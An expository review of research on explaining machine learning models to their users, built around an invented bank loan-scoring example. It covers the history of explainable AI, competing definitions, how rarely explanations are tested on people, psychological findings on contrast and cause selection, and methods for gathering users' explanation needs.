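# Designing explanations of machine learning models for the people who use them

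## What an explanation of a model is, and which fields study it

An explanation of a machine learning model is meant to help a person understand why the model gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. People want explanations for different reasons. A loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused, the bank's staff want to know whether to act on the model's score, engineers look for faults, and regulators check for unlawful grounds for decisions. Most of the research is called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) and comes from machine learning, human-computer interaction (HCI, the study of how people use computers) and the social sciences, chiefly psychology.

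### The basic terms, on one loan

In an invented example, a bank uses a model to decide whether to approve loans. A model in this sense is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past examples, here the bank's records of old loans. For each new applicant, the bank enters facts such as income, debts and payment history, which are called features. The model's output, or prediction, is a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the applicant looks more like past customers who repaid. The bank lends at 0.50 or above, and the average applicant scores 0.70. One applicant has debts equal to 45% of income and has missed two payments. This applicant scores 0.42, so the bank turns the application down.

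If the model is a short scoring sheet that a loan officer could add up by hand, it is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can follow how it arrives at 0.42 without a separate explanation. An opaque model, or black box, is too large or complicated for a person to follow. For example, *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to label a single picture.

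Nobody can follow that, so researchers use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure describes how the finished model behaves. In the loan case, the procedure might make many small changes to the applicant's record, measure how the score changes, and report that the missed payments lowered it the most. This is a local explanation because it concerns one applicant. A global explanation covers the whole model, for instance by showing how the score falls as debts rise. An applicant can know why the bank rejected one application without knowing how it treats other applicants. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, make the general point that knowing the reasons for a single output does not give users a working understanding of the system.

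Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model computes. An explanation that attributes the score of 0.42 to the missed payments is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds, if the model would have given the same score without them. Simulatability is how well a person can predict model outputs they have not seen. A researcher could test it by giving a loan officer ten new applications and asking which will score above 0.50. Reliance means acting on the model's advice. It is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude, so an officer who distrusts the model may still follow its advice because the queue is long.

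An explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model without helping anyone predict what the model will do, as a printout of all ResNet's parameters would be. Gilpin and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between a description's accuracy and its simplicity. They also repeat a warning that people who rate explanations tend to favour simple ones, so a researcher who designs by their ratings may build a persuasive system instead of a transparent one. In the loan office, such an explanation would make officers follow the score more often, including when the score is wrong.

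### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

The field has never agreed on its vocabulary. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) found general agreement that systems should be explainable or interpretable, but no agreement on what those words mean. They attributed this to the several communities that use the words. *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* (2020) notes that authors often use the terms interchangeably while assuming different things. "Transparency", for example, can mean publishing the source code or letting experts audit the system.

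Some of the definitions nearly reverse each other. Gilpin and colleagues treat "explainable" as the stricter standard. In their usage, every explainable model is interpretable, but an interpretable one may lack the completeness that an audit requires. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "explainability" for post-hoc methods and "interpretable" for models designed so that people can follow them, which they prefer where feasible. A reader who applies one paper's definitions to the other will mistake the less favorable term for the more favorable one.

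Another usage comes from HCI, where Benjamin, Kinkeldey and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Strategies as an Empirical-Analytical Lens*, regard an explanation as the product of an algorithm and say that interpretability also depends on how a person makes sense of that product. They had learned this from showing staff at a natural history institution a map that grouped research projects by theme. The staff took the map as a picture of how things really were, but the designers had meant it to suggest who might work together.

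From here on, "interpretable" describes only a model that a person can follow as built. A "post-hoc explanation" is an account of a model that a separate procedure produces after training. "Explainable" appears only in the name of the field. People disagree about whether a bank should use an opaque model for such a decision at all.

### From expert systems to DARPA's programme

The idea that a program should answer "why?" is about fifty years old. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, diagnosed infections and suggested treatments by applying if-then rules supplied by experts. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) recounts that a physician could ask MYCIN "Why?" or "How?" and see the chain of inferences behind a decision. Mueller and colleagues describe a similar exchange with XPLAIN, which grew out of a program that gave advice on the heart drug digitalis. When XPLAIN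 requested a patient's serum calcium level, the user could ask why. It replied that it was trying to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that calcium was the sensitivity it was now checking.

Such answers were about as faithful as an explanation can be, since they restated the rules and goals the program was working through, but they were still disappointing. One MYCIN rule held that if a patient has an infection and lives in California's San Joaquin Valley, the infection may be fungal. The program could display the rule, but it had no information on why living in the valley matters. In 1988 the computer scientists Johanna Moore and William Swartout called this mistake the "recap as explanation" myth, the belief that playing back a program's steps explains them. They noted that, of 15 abilities desired in a diagnostic program, explaining its decisions to physicians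 ranked first and never making a wrong diagnosis ranked fourteenth. MYCIN also faced practical obstacles. The wards had no computer terminals at the time, somebody had to type in all the data by hand, and a consultation took 20 minutes.

Researchers tried to fix this in later systems. NEOMYCIN, a descendant of MYCIN, stored its diagnostic strategy separately from the medical facts so its explanations could cover both. GUIDON used MYCIN's rules for teaching, working backwards from a student's questions and hypotheses to find the rules the student had overlooked. Moore and Swartout wanted explanation to become a conversation, with follow-up questions and different answers for different users. Expert systems then fell out of favour, and research on explaining them declined too. Mueller and colleagues call the roughly two decades from the early 1990s the "explainability winter".

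Research on explanation slowed less in HCI. Cheap sensors and mobile devices had led to systems that acted on inferences about what people were doing, and the owner of a smart thermostat, for example, could not always tell what it had sensed or why it had changed the temperature. *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems* (Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2018) traces the research that followed. Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards proposed that such a system should show its users what information it has, how it got that information and what it is doing with it. Other researchers built interfaces that let ordinary users inspect and correct a machine-learned program.

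Machine learning researchers returned to the question in large numbers around 2016, after their most accurate models had become opaque. That year, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME, a method that varies an input, observes the black box's outputs and fits a small, simple model to its behaviour around that input. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, also announced its explainable AI programme in 2016 and launched it in May 2017. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe three strategies: altering deep networks so that they learn more explainable features, building interpretable models, and inferring a simpler model from a black box, as LIME does. Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth, which produced the review by Mueller and colleagues, worked on the psychology of explanation.

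The agency chose the word "explainable" partly to signal that interest in psychology, which also shaped its plan for testing. According to Gunning and Aha, an explanation works to the extent that it helps people, and nobody can measure that automatically. The agency therefore planned experiments in which people would do a task with explanations, without them, with partial ones, and with a conventional system that offered none. The experimenters would record people's satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance on the task, and whether they trusted the system appropriately.

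### What each field counts as success

Suppose a post-hoc explanation of the refused loan reads, "The two missed payments lowered the score the most." A machine learning researcher will ask whether this is true of the model. Researchers usually test this by changing or deleting the missed payments, rerunning the model and checking whether the score changes as the explanation implies.

An HCI researcher wants to know whether the explanation helps anyone. In a typical experiment, the researcher would give the explanation to only half of a group of loan officers, then compare the two halves' decisions.

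Psychologists study what people accept as an explanation, and Tim Miller's review of the social sciences brought much of that work to the attention of computer scientists. Miller stresses that people ask why one thing happened and not another. Mueller and colleagues report in their review that people prefer explanations that name a single cause, and will believe an explanation with gaps in its reasoning. They caution that most of the experiments used schoolchildren, or college students working on simplified problems, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to an officer using a complex credit model.

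An explanation that meets one of these standards may fail another. It may correctly report that the missed payments moved the score the most, yet not help the officers make better decisions. The fields therefore need each other's results, and Abdul and colleagues measured how much they drew on them. They used 289 core papers on explanation and the 12,412 papers that cite them to draw a map, which places two groups of papers close together when the same later papers cite both. Recommender systems, software agents and context-aware devices formed a dense centre. Interpretable machine learning and algorithmic fairness were developing mostly on their own, with few links to the older work on expert systems, and interaction design lay far from cognitive psychology. The fields also evaluated their work differently, with research on intelligent interfaces focusing on tests with real users and machine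 learning papers mostly relying on commonly available datasets.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

That map dates from 2018. Two newer counts measure the distance more directly, but they differ by a factor of about fifteen.

The lower figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Working with a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of scholarly papers, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. A narrower search kept the 253 that also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Three people assessed each of these and set aside 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 reported some kind of study with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254. The other 109 mentioned human evaluation but didn't report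 any. Of the 128 papers with a study, 13 did not state how many people took part.

The 0.7% is a minimum, because nobody scored the 18,001 papers outside the narrower search. That search paired "human" or "user" with words such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" and "interview" but left out "study", so it would miss a paper whose abstract mentions only "a user study". Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may be imprecise, but point out that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%.

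In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. They filtered abstracts by keyword, then had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, select the papers mainly about explainability and answer 20 true-or-false questions about what each one claimed. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% tested faithfulness and 11% ran a user study. Only 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve.

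The team checked 25 randomly chosen answers from the language model by hand and agreed with 22 of them (88%). Because those answers were spread over 20 questions, they are too few to show how well the model identified user studies in particular, and the 12% error rate is as large as the estimated share of papers with user studies. That share stayed between about 9% and 11% at all six conference meetings in the sample, which supports the estimate, though a consistent bias would look just as steady. The same procedure gave 19% at a 2025 computer vision conference and 20% at a 2025 language processing conference.

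Most of the gap between 0.7% and 11% probably comes from differences in method. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked every paper in their sample for user studies, while Suh and colleagues checked only papers whose title or abstract contained the right phrase. The samples differ too. The Scopus search covered a decade of work from every discipline, including scientific studies that use explanations to discover how something in nature works and may not need a user study. The 617 papers come from three selective conferences, and neither they nor the two later samples include HCI venues, where user studies are more common. An older survey by Meike Nauta and colleagues found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences included an evaluation with users. For machine learning itself, 10% to 20% is more believable than under 1%, but it is still low for a field whose explanations are meant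 for people to understand.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 people who work with explanations. Nine used only interpretable models, so the main results cover the other 34, most of them academics. Twenty-four of these had used feature attribution, which scores each feature's contribution to an output, and they named 16 different techniques for it. Eighteen chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and ten because rigorous research supported it. To check whether the explanations were correct, 15 compared them with expert knowledge, 12 used a quantitative metric and four ran a user study. Eight did not check. Fifteen did not know how to judge an explanation's quality, and the same number had trouble communicating the results to end users.

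Even so, 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. People who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer the survey. Moshkovitz and colleagues also cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

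## What people expect from an answer to "why?"

Designers of explanation methods have mostly relied on their own sense of what makes a good explanation. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, examined the reading list of a 2017 workshop, which consisted of papers that researchers in the field had suggested as relevant. Of the 17 papers on explanation, at most five cited research on how people explain things to each other, and only one based its method on that research. Miller and colleagues offer this tiny sample only as an illustration. Borrowing a phrase from the software designer Alan Cooper, they warn that "the inmates are running the asylum" because experts are building explanations for people like themselves.

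Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew four conclusions. People ask why one thing happened instead of another. They expect to hear one or two causes, not all of them. Statistics alone don't satisfy them. And they treat an explanation as part of a conversation, in which the speaker takes into account what the listener already knows. Most of the experiments behind these conclusions concern people explaining everyday events such as accidents and fights, so the conclusions may not hold for explanations of a credit model.

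### Fact and foil

If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the asker expected the door to stay shut, but useless if the asker wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot is a reason to do either. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the event that happened the fact, and the alternative the asker has in mind the foil. Under his "Difference Condition", a good answer cites something that helped cause the fact and has no counterpart in the case of the foil.

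The best explanation for the refused loan depends on the foil. Suppose the model would have scored the applicant above 0.50 if they had either missed no payments instead of two or had debts at 20% of income instead of 45%. If the applicant asks why a neighbour with two missed payments and debts at 20% got a loan, the answer is the difference in debts. But the applicant also got a loan two years ago, with the same debts as now and no missed payments, so the missed payments explain why the result has changed since then.

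| Question | Foil | Difference to cite |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the bank refuse me rather than approve me? | Approval of the same application | The missed payments or the debts, since changing either would have been enough |
| Why did it refuse me when it approved my neighbour? | The neighbour's approval | The debts, since both people missed two payments |
| Why did it refuse me when it approved me two years ago? | The earlier approval | The missed payments, since the debts have not changed |

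A standard letter blaming the missed payments would mislead the applicant who asked about the neighbour.

Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, separates the first question, which compares the real outcome with an imagined one, from the other two, which compare two real outcomes. Methods that search for an imagined input with a different outcome produce counterfactual explanations. For two real cases, Germund Hesslow proposed a test with two conditions. A cause explains why one case has a property that the comparison cases lack if:

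1. the comparison cases would also have had the property, had the cause been present in them; and
2. the case in question would not have had the property, had the cause been absent.

In Hesslow's example, a barn burned down after someone dropped a cigarette in the hay. The cigarette meets both conditions, but oxygen fails the first because other barns contain oxygen and don't burn. In the comparison with the neighbour, the debts meet both conditions, but the missed payments fail the first because the neighbour also missed payments and still got the loan. A designer can test both conditions by editing the two records and rerunning the model.

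The philosopher Dennis Temple objected that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary why-question about a longer statement. Lipton replied that a full answer to the second question would have to explain both P and the absence of Q. For the barn, it would have to list every cause of the fire, including the oxygen, and explain why barns don't usually burn, which is more than anyone asking about the barn wants.

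Lipton's reply seems right about most everyday questions and has some experimental support. Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some people to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a category. The describers mentioned more features, while the explainers concentrated on those that distinguished the categories. But Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some why-questions have no foil. People ask them out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and the answer has to be an unbroken causal story. A regulator who wants to know how the bank's model arrives at its scores is asking this kind of question, so pointing to a single difference would not answer it.

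People who ask "why?" often don't state the foil, the alternative they want the outcome compared with. Miller suggests that a system could then assume the normal case, and answer "Why did you refuse me?" by explaining how the applicant differs from a typical approved one. The safer design lets the asker choose the comparison and, when the system has to guess, includes the guess in the answer.

### Selecting from the causes

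A foil narrows the list of causes but may leave more than one, as in the first question in the table. The psychologist Denis Hilton diagrammed a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident and found more than 20 events and 30 causes in it. People explaining such an accident mention only a few.

In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read about a Mr Jones, who dies when a teenager under the influence of drugs drives a truck into his car. In one version he had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had left work early. Participants then completed a sentence beginning "If only", and each group more often wished away the unusual event in its own version. Hilton and Ben Slugoski built a theory on this preference for abnormal causes. The Challenger space shuttle could not have exploded in 1986 without oxygen in the atmosphere, but oxygen is present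 at every launch, so people cite the faulty seals.

People also focus on events that someone could have controlled. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues wrote a story about a Mr Bianchi, who comes home too late to save his wife. He had stopped at a bar, and three things outside his control, such as heavy traffic, had also delayed him. Participants overwhelmingly chose to undo the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the order of events and whether or not it was normal for him. Judgements of cause also overlap with judgements of blame. In another experiment that Miller describes, two people each take a pen, one of them without permission, leaving none. Participants rated the rule-breaker's action as a cause more than three times as strongly as the other person's.

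For the refused loan, these criteria don't all favour the same cause. If most applicants carry some debt and few have missed two payments, the missed payments are more abnormal. They are also more blameworthy, so citing them may sound like a reprimand. Control could favour either cause, depending on whether it refers to the past or the future. The applicant could perhaps have paid on time but can't change that now, whereas paying down debt is still possible. The experiments measured what people wish had gone differently, but an applicant who plans to apply again needs to know about the debts. A designer therefore shouldn't simply copy the choice people make when they look back on an accident.

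### Causes before probabilities

Miller argues that a generalisation makes a poor explanation. In his example, a student asks why they got only 50% on an exam, and the teacher replies that most students scored around 50%. The student wants to know what caused their own mark. A bank makes the same mistake when it tells an applicant that "most people with your profile are refused". Designers should first name what affected the score, then add statistics if they help.

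People also give less weight to an explanation's probability than one might expect. Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who has gained weight and feels tired and sick. The participants preferred one explanation, that Cheryl is pregnant, to three separate ones (no exercise, mononucleosis and a stomach virus). Tania Lombrozo pointed out that if they assumed all four conditions were equally common, pregnancy was also the likeliest explanation, so they may not have been favouring simplicity. Lombrozo therefore ran a similar experiment in which some participants learned how common each disease was, and the combination of diseases was likelier than the single one. These participants still leaned towards the simple explanation, though less strongly, and switched only when the combination was much more likely. The bias shrank again when Lombrozo gave them the probability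 of the combination directly, so people do take probabilities into account when they don't have to calculate them.

Causal explanations of a machine learning model's output soon end in a statistical generalisation. The missed payments caused the low score, in the sense that the score would have been higher without them. But the model lowers the score for missed payments because past customers who missed payments repaid less often. If the applicant asks why that should count against someone who was in hospital at the time, the model contains no further explanation, just as MYCIN contained none for its rule about the San Joaquin Valley. Someone at the bank has to give the reason or admit that there isn't one.

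### Explanation as conversation

Hilton argued that explaining an event has two stages, finding its causes and then telling somebody what they are. The ordinary rules of conversation apply to the second stage. The philosopher Paul Grice had set these out as maxims, which say that speakers should say what they believe and have evidence for, say as much as the listener needs and no more, keep to what is relevant, and be clear.

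Slugoski and colleagues tested whether explainers adapt to the listener. They gave participants a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. Participants then explained the assault to someone they were told already knew about George's character, the circumstances of the fight, or neither. The participants chose causes they thought the listener didn't know. In the loan office, the applicant remembers the missed payments but may not know that debts at 45% of income count as high. The loan officer can see both figures on the screen and only needs to know how much weight the model gives them.

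Adding irrelevant facts also does harm. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student named David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the description included irrelevant details, predictions were less extreme in both cases. In a follow-up, Tetlock and colleagues told some participants that a random process had picked the details, and the effect disappeared. People seem to have assumed, in line with Grice's maxims, that nobody would mention a fact without a reason. Similarly, listing 40 features of an application when only two had much effect on the score can lead readers to assume that all 40 matter and to give those two too little weight.

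### The illusion of explanatory depth

A listener who feels satisfied with an explanation may still not have understood it. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published a set of experiments on how well people judge their own understanding. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of these, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

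People rated their understanding of how something works lower after they had tried to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Some of the drop may instead have occurred because people understood the question differently the first time. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, "How does this work?" can mean "How do I use it?", and someone who can operate a device may answer that easier question instead. Loan officers could make the same mistake, since they know what to do with a score of 0.42 without knowing how the model computes it.

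Learners seem particularly likely to overestimate their understanding of something when somebody explains it to them, according to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*. A designer who asks officers whether an explanation helped them understand the model may therefore measure only how well they think they understand it. Asking them first to predict the model's score on a new application could help both the designer and the officers notice gaps in the officers' understanding.

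Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, takes a more hopeful view of these gaps. Lay explanations are coarse and often inconsistent, but scientists' explanations may not be so different, and science works because scientists learn to draw on what others understand. By that argument, an officer can manage with a partial understanding of the model if they know it is partial and can ask somebody who knows more.

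### Explanations without content

People may even accept an explanation that contains no information. The usual evidence is an experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people at a university library's copying machine and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, some also heard an empty or "placebic" reason, "because I have to make copies", and the rest also heard a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as big if the experimenter had more.

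| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Big favour | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for big ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a habitual script when little is at stake, and pay attention to the content of a reason when the favour would inconvenience them.

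Popular accounts tend to leave out the second half of that conclusion, and the evidence for the first half is weak. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) pooled the two kinds of favour and found that 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given an empty one and 62.5% when given a real one. The empty reason added 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of 11 points. For small favours alone it added 33 points, with a standard error of 14, but this was one of many comparisons the researchers could have made. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypotheses.

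Folkes repeated the copying-machine request in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) but did not reproduce the result. People complied less with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick", so they were listening to the reason. However, Folkes had changed the wording and conditions, which makes this a partial replication. Langer's group replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which Gelman observes is a much weaker claim than the one the study is famous for.

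Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea in software. They asked 30 people, all with a background in computing, to plan meals for an imagined mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app, a mock-up that calculated nothing, recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw descriptions of how the app supposedly used the mother's details to work out calories and nutrients.

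Two of the ten people who got no explanation agreed they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who got empty explanations and all ten who got real ones. Eight people in the empty group felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six in the real group. Nobody without an explanation chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

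With ten people in a group, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as none against four about 9% of the time. The difference in trust is too large to attribute to chance so easily, but the word "because" may not have caused it. The empty explanation on the lunch screen also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, and some participants mentioned that promise when they explained their choice. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. By contrast, fewer of those who saw plausible but unfaithful explanations followed the AI than of those who saw none.

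These results justify comparing a real explanation with an empty one as well as with none, as Eiband and colleagues recommend, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the explanation's content made the difference. They don't establish that people will accept any explanation. In the loan office, the officer with a long queue of routine cases is more like someone asked for a small favour than the applicant is, since the applicant has every reason to read the letter closely.

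### Whether the findings carry over to machines

The case that people expect the same things from a machine's explanations as from a person's is strongest for contrast, which means explaining why one thing happened rather than another. Brian Lim and Anind Dey found that users of context-aware applications often asked "Why not?" Users of a virtual aviation pilot also wanted information about the alternatives.

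Other habits of explanation fit machine learning models less well. Bertram Malle's work shows that people explain one another's behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions, and Maartje de Graaf and Malle argue that people will expect the same kind of explanation from artificial agents. A scoring model does not worry, so "The system was worried about your debts" would be inaccurate, even though it would sound natural. The bank does have reasons for its choices, such as setting the cut-off at 0.50, and an applicant may well want to hear them.

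Selection is riskier. A person explaining a fire can leave out the oxygen because the listener already knows about it, but users of an opaque model have no such background knowledge. Suppose the bank's model also lowers the score of everyone in the applicant's postcode. The neighbour lives there too, so comparing the two cannot reveal this. If most of the bank's customers come from the area, the postcode won't look abnormal either. Choosing causes by contrast and abnormality keeps the explanation short, but here it would leave out the postcode, the cause a regulator most needs to see.

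One experiment with a real system suggests that users notice when an explanation leaves too much out. Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they covered all the causes). Explanations that were both sound and complete gave people the most accurate picture of the system, but took more effort to use. People liked the sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification when they got them. This conflicts somewhat with the advice to name one or two causes, but a system can do both by giving a short answer first and making the rest easy to find.

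Defenders of selection can reply that nobody gives a complete explanation. Heck (2026) makes this point about science in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, using the philosopher J. L. Mackie's definition of a cause as one necessary part of a larger set of conditions that together produce the result. If every explanation leaves something out, the important questions are who decides what to omit and for what purpose.

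The explainer's purpose may differ from the listener's. Miller acknowledges that an explainer may want trust while the listener wants understanding. He suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation could be better if the aim is to get people to act in some positive way. This is hard to defend in a loan office, where the bank benefits when a refused applicant goes away satisfied. Miller later proposed that systems stop recommending decisions and instead give people evidence for and against their options. Physicians explain a diagnosis differently to patients and to colleagues. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) recommends that AI systems adapt in the same way, but warns that a system able to model its listener's mind can also use that ability to deceive. *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent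 Systems* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2019) describes how explanations could become "dark patterns", interfaces that deliberately deceive users for someone else's benefit.

An explanation can be selective without being false. A bank can mention the missed payments and leave out the debts, as long as the missed payments really lowered the score and the applicant can ask for the rest. These conditions rule out invented causes, but they still allow the bank to always mention the missed payments and never the postcode. To catch this, someone outside the bank has to be able to choose the foil, for instance by asking why this applicant scored lower than one with the same record who lives across town.

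## Finding out who needs the explanation and for what

Many of the practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed might have had less trouble communicating explanations to end users if they had settled beforehand what those users needed. For the bank, that would mean working through five steps before choosing an explanation method:

1. List the people the model affects, including those who never see its output.
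2. For each of them, identify the decision or action they face. A refused applicant, for example, can dispute the refusal, reapply later or try another lender.
3. Collect their questions in their own words.
4. Learn how they think the system works, so that the explanation can build on what they have right and correct what they have wrong.
5. Write down what the explanation must enable them to do, concretely enough that a test could show it had failed.

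These steps combine several published methods. Developers have no standard practice for this work, as Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*

### Describing people by what they know and want

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues against grouping the people who need explanations by role or level of expertise. A doctor and a patient are both "consumers" of a diagnostic model, but they need different explanations. A scale from novice to expert also ignores what people know from experience.

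Suresh and colleagues instead describe a person by three kinds of knowledge. Formal knowledge is textbook theory, instrumental knowledge is skill with tools, and personal knowledge comes from experience and culture. A person may have any of these kinds of knowledge about machine learning, the subject of the data (here, lending) or the "milieu", meaning the physical and social surroundings. A loan officer may know a lot about lending but little about machine learning. The applicant may be the only person who knows that the missed payments happened during a stay in hospital.

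Suresh and colleagues list people's needs separately from their knowledge. They name seven objectives: improving the model, checking that it complies with rules, deciding how to act on its output, justifying that action to others, finding out how one's data are used, learning about the subject, and contesting a decision. Separating needs from knowledge prevents some bad assumptions, such as the common one among designers that finding faults is the developer's job. An applicant may be the first to notice that a "missed" payment was the bank's error.

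For the loan model, the first two steps and a first guess at the others might look like this:

| Person | Relevant knowledge | Decision or action | Typical question | What the explanation must enable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Their own finances | Dispute, reapply or go elsewhere | What would have got me the loan? | Spotting errors in the record and finding a change that would alter the result |
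| Loan officer | Lending and customers | Follow the score, override it or request documents | Does the score reflect what I can see in this file? | Recognising cases where the score is unreliable |
| Developer | Machine learning and the bank's data | Release, correct or withdraw the model | Which applicants does it get wrong? | Tracing errors to a feature or to the training data |
| Regulator | Law and the history of lending | Accept the model or order changes | Does living in this postcode lower the score? | Checking the whole model for unlawful grounds |

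A list of the features that lowered one applicant's score would help the applicant somewhat but would help the regulator very little, because the regulator has to know how the model treats everybody. The regulator also needs to know the social context. Suresh and colleagues, who also use a loan model as an example, consider an explanation incomplete if it omits the reasons behind a pattern in the data, such as redlining, the practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods. That standard seems right for an audit but too demanding for a refusal letter.

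### Collecting questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, offer a ready-made list of questions for the third step. (This is Sarah Miller of IBM, not Tim Miller.) Their question bank has nine main categories, shown here with questions about the loan:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | Which past customers did the model learn from? |
| Output | What does a score of 0.42 mean, and how does the bank use it? |
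| Performance | How often is the model wrong about people like me? |
| How | What does it generally take into account? |
| Why | Why did I score 0.42? |
| Why not | Why didn't I score above 0.50? |
| What if | What would I score if I paid off my car? |
| How to be that | What is the least I could change to be approved? |
| How to still be this | How much could my debts fall before the answer changed? |

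Liao and colleagues first worked out which questions each explanation method available at the time could answer. They then interviewed 20 designers and user researchers at IBM about what the users of their products asked, and collected 170 questions. Of these, 124 fitted the nine categories. The team set aside 22 others as too specific to one product and used the remaining 24 to add five forms of question, including ones about how the system changes over time and what its technical terms mean.

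A bank of questions built this way may favour questions that existing methods can answer, and the designers reported their users' questions second-hand. In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) therefore tested the bank with users themselves. They asked 12 art historians to think aloud for about 25 minutes while searching museum collections with an image-recognition tool, without prompting them to ask for explanations. Three researchers then matched what the historians said to the questions in the bank. They had to add 11 questions, including what a button did, whether the system was learning from the user, and who was responsible for it. They also found some existing questions hard to tell apart, such as "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?"

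The question bank therefore works better as a checklist for gaps than as a substitute for talking to people. A credit model's developers could easily overlook the question about responsibility, which a refused applicant is quite likely to ask.

### From questions to requirements

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) built a procedure around the question bank in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*. Designers collect questions from users, group and rank them, choose explanation methods with the engineers, and then repeatedly revise and test a design. If users are hard to reach, the team can pick the questions that seem to apply from the bank itself. If the system is unfamiliar, the team can describe a scenario or show a rough prototype to prompt questions.

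The team tried the procedure on a model that predicted which hospital patients were at risk of events such as an unplanned admission. It interviewed nine doctors and research nurses, four of them from IBM's side, and asked what they would want to know about such a system. For each question they raised, it asked why they would ask it and what a good answer would look like. They came up with 54 questions. All nine asked why a patient was at risk, six asked what would reduce the risk, five asked about the training data and four about performance. Those four wanted to know which patients the model handled badly, and none of them mentioned a standard accuracy measure.

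Users' reasons for asking mattered as much as their questions, because the same "why" could come from someone looking for the next step in treatment or someone wondering whether to believe the prediction. The team used these reasons to write five requirements, one of which was that the system should help users find the most actionable next step. The first design failed that requirement. It listed the changes that would most reduce the predicted risk, but some of them, such as changes to a patient's medical history, were impossible. One participant said they couldn't be "calling everyone born in July". The revised design excluded features that nobody can change and linked others to actions a clinician could take. For example, it linked a risk of pneumonia to information about the vaccine and a way to order it.

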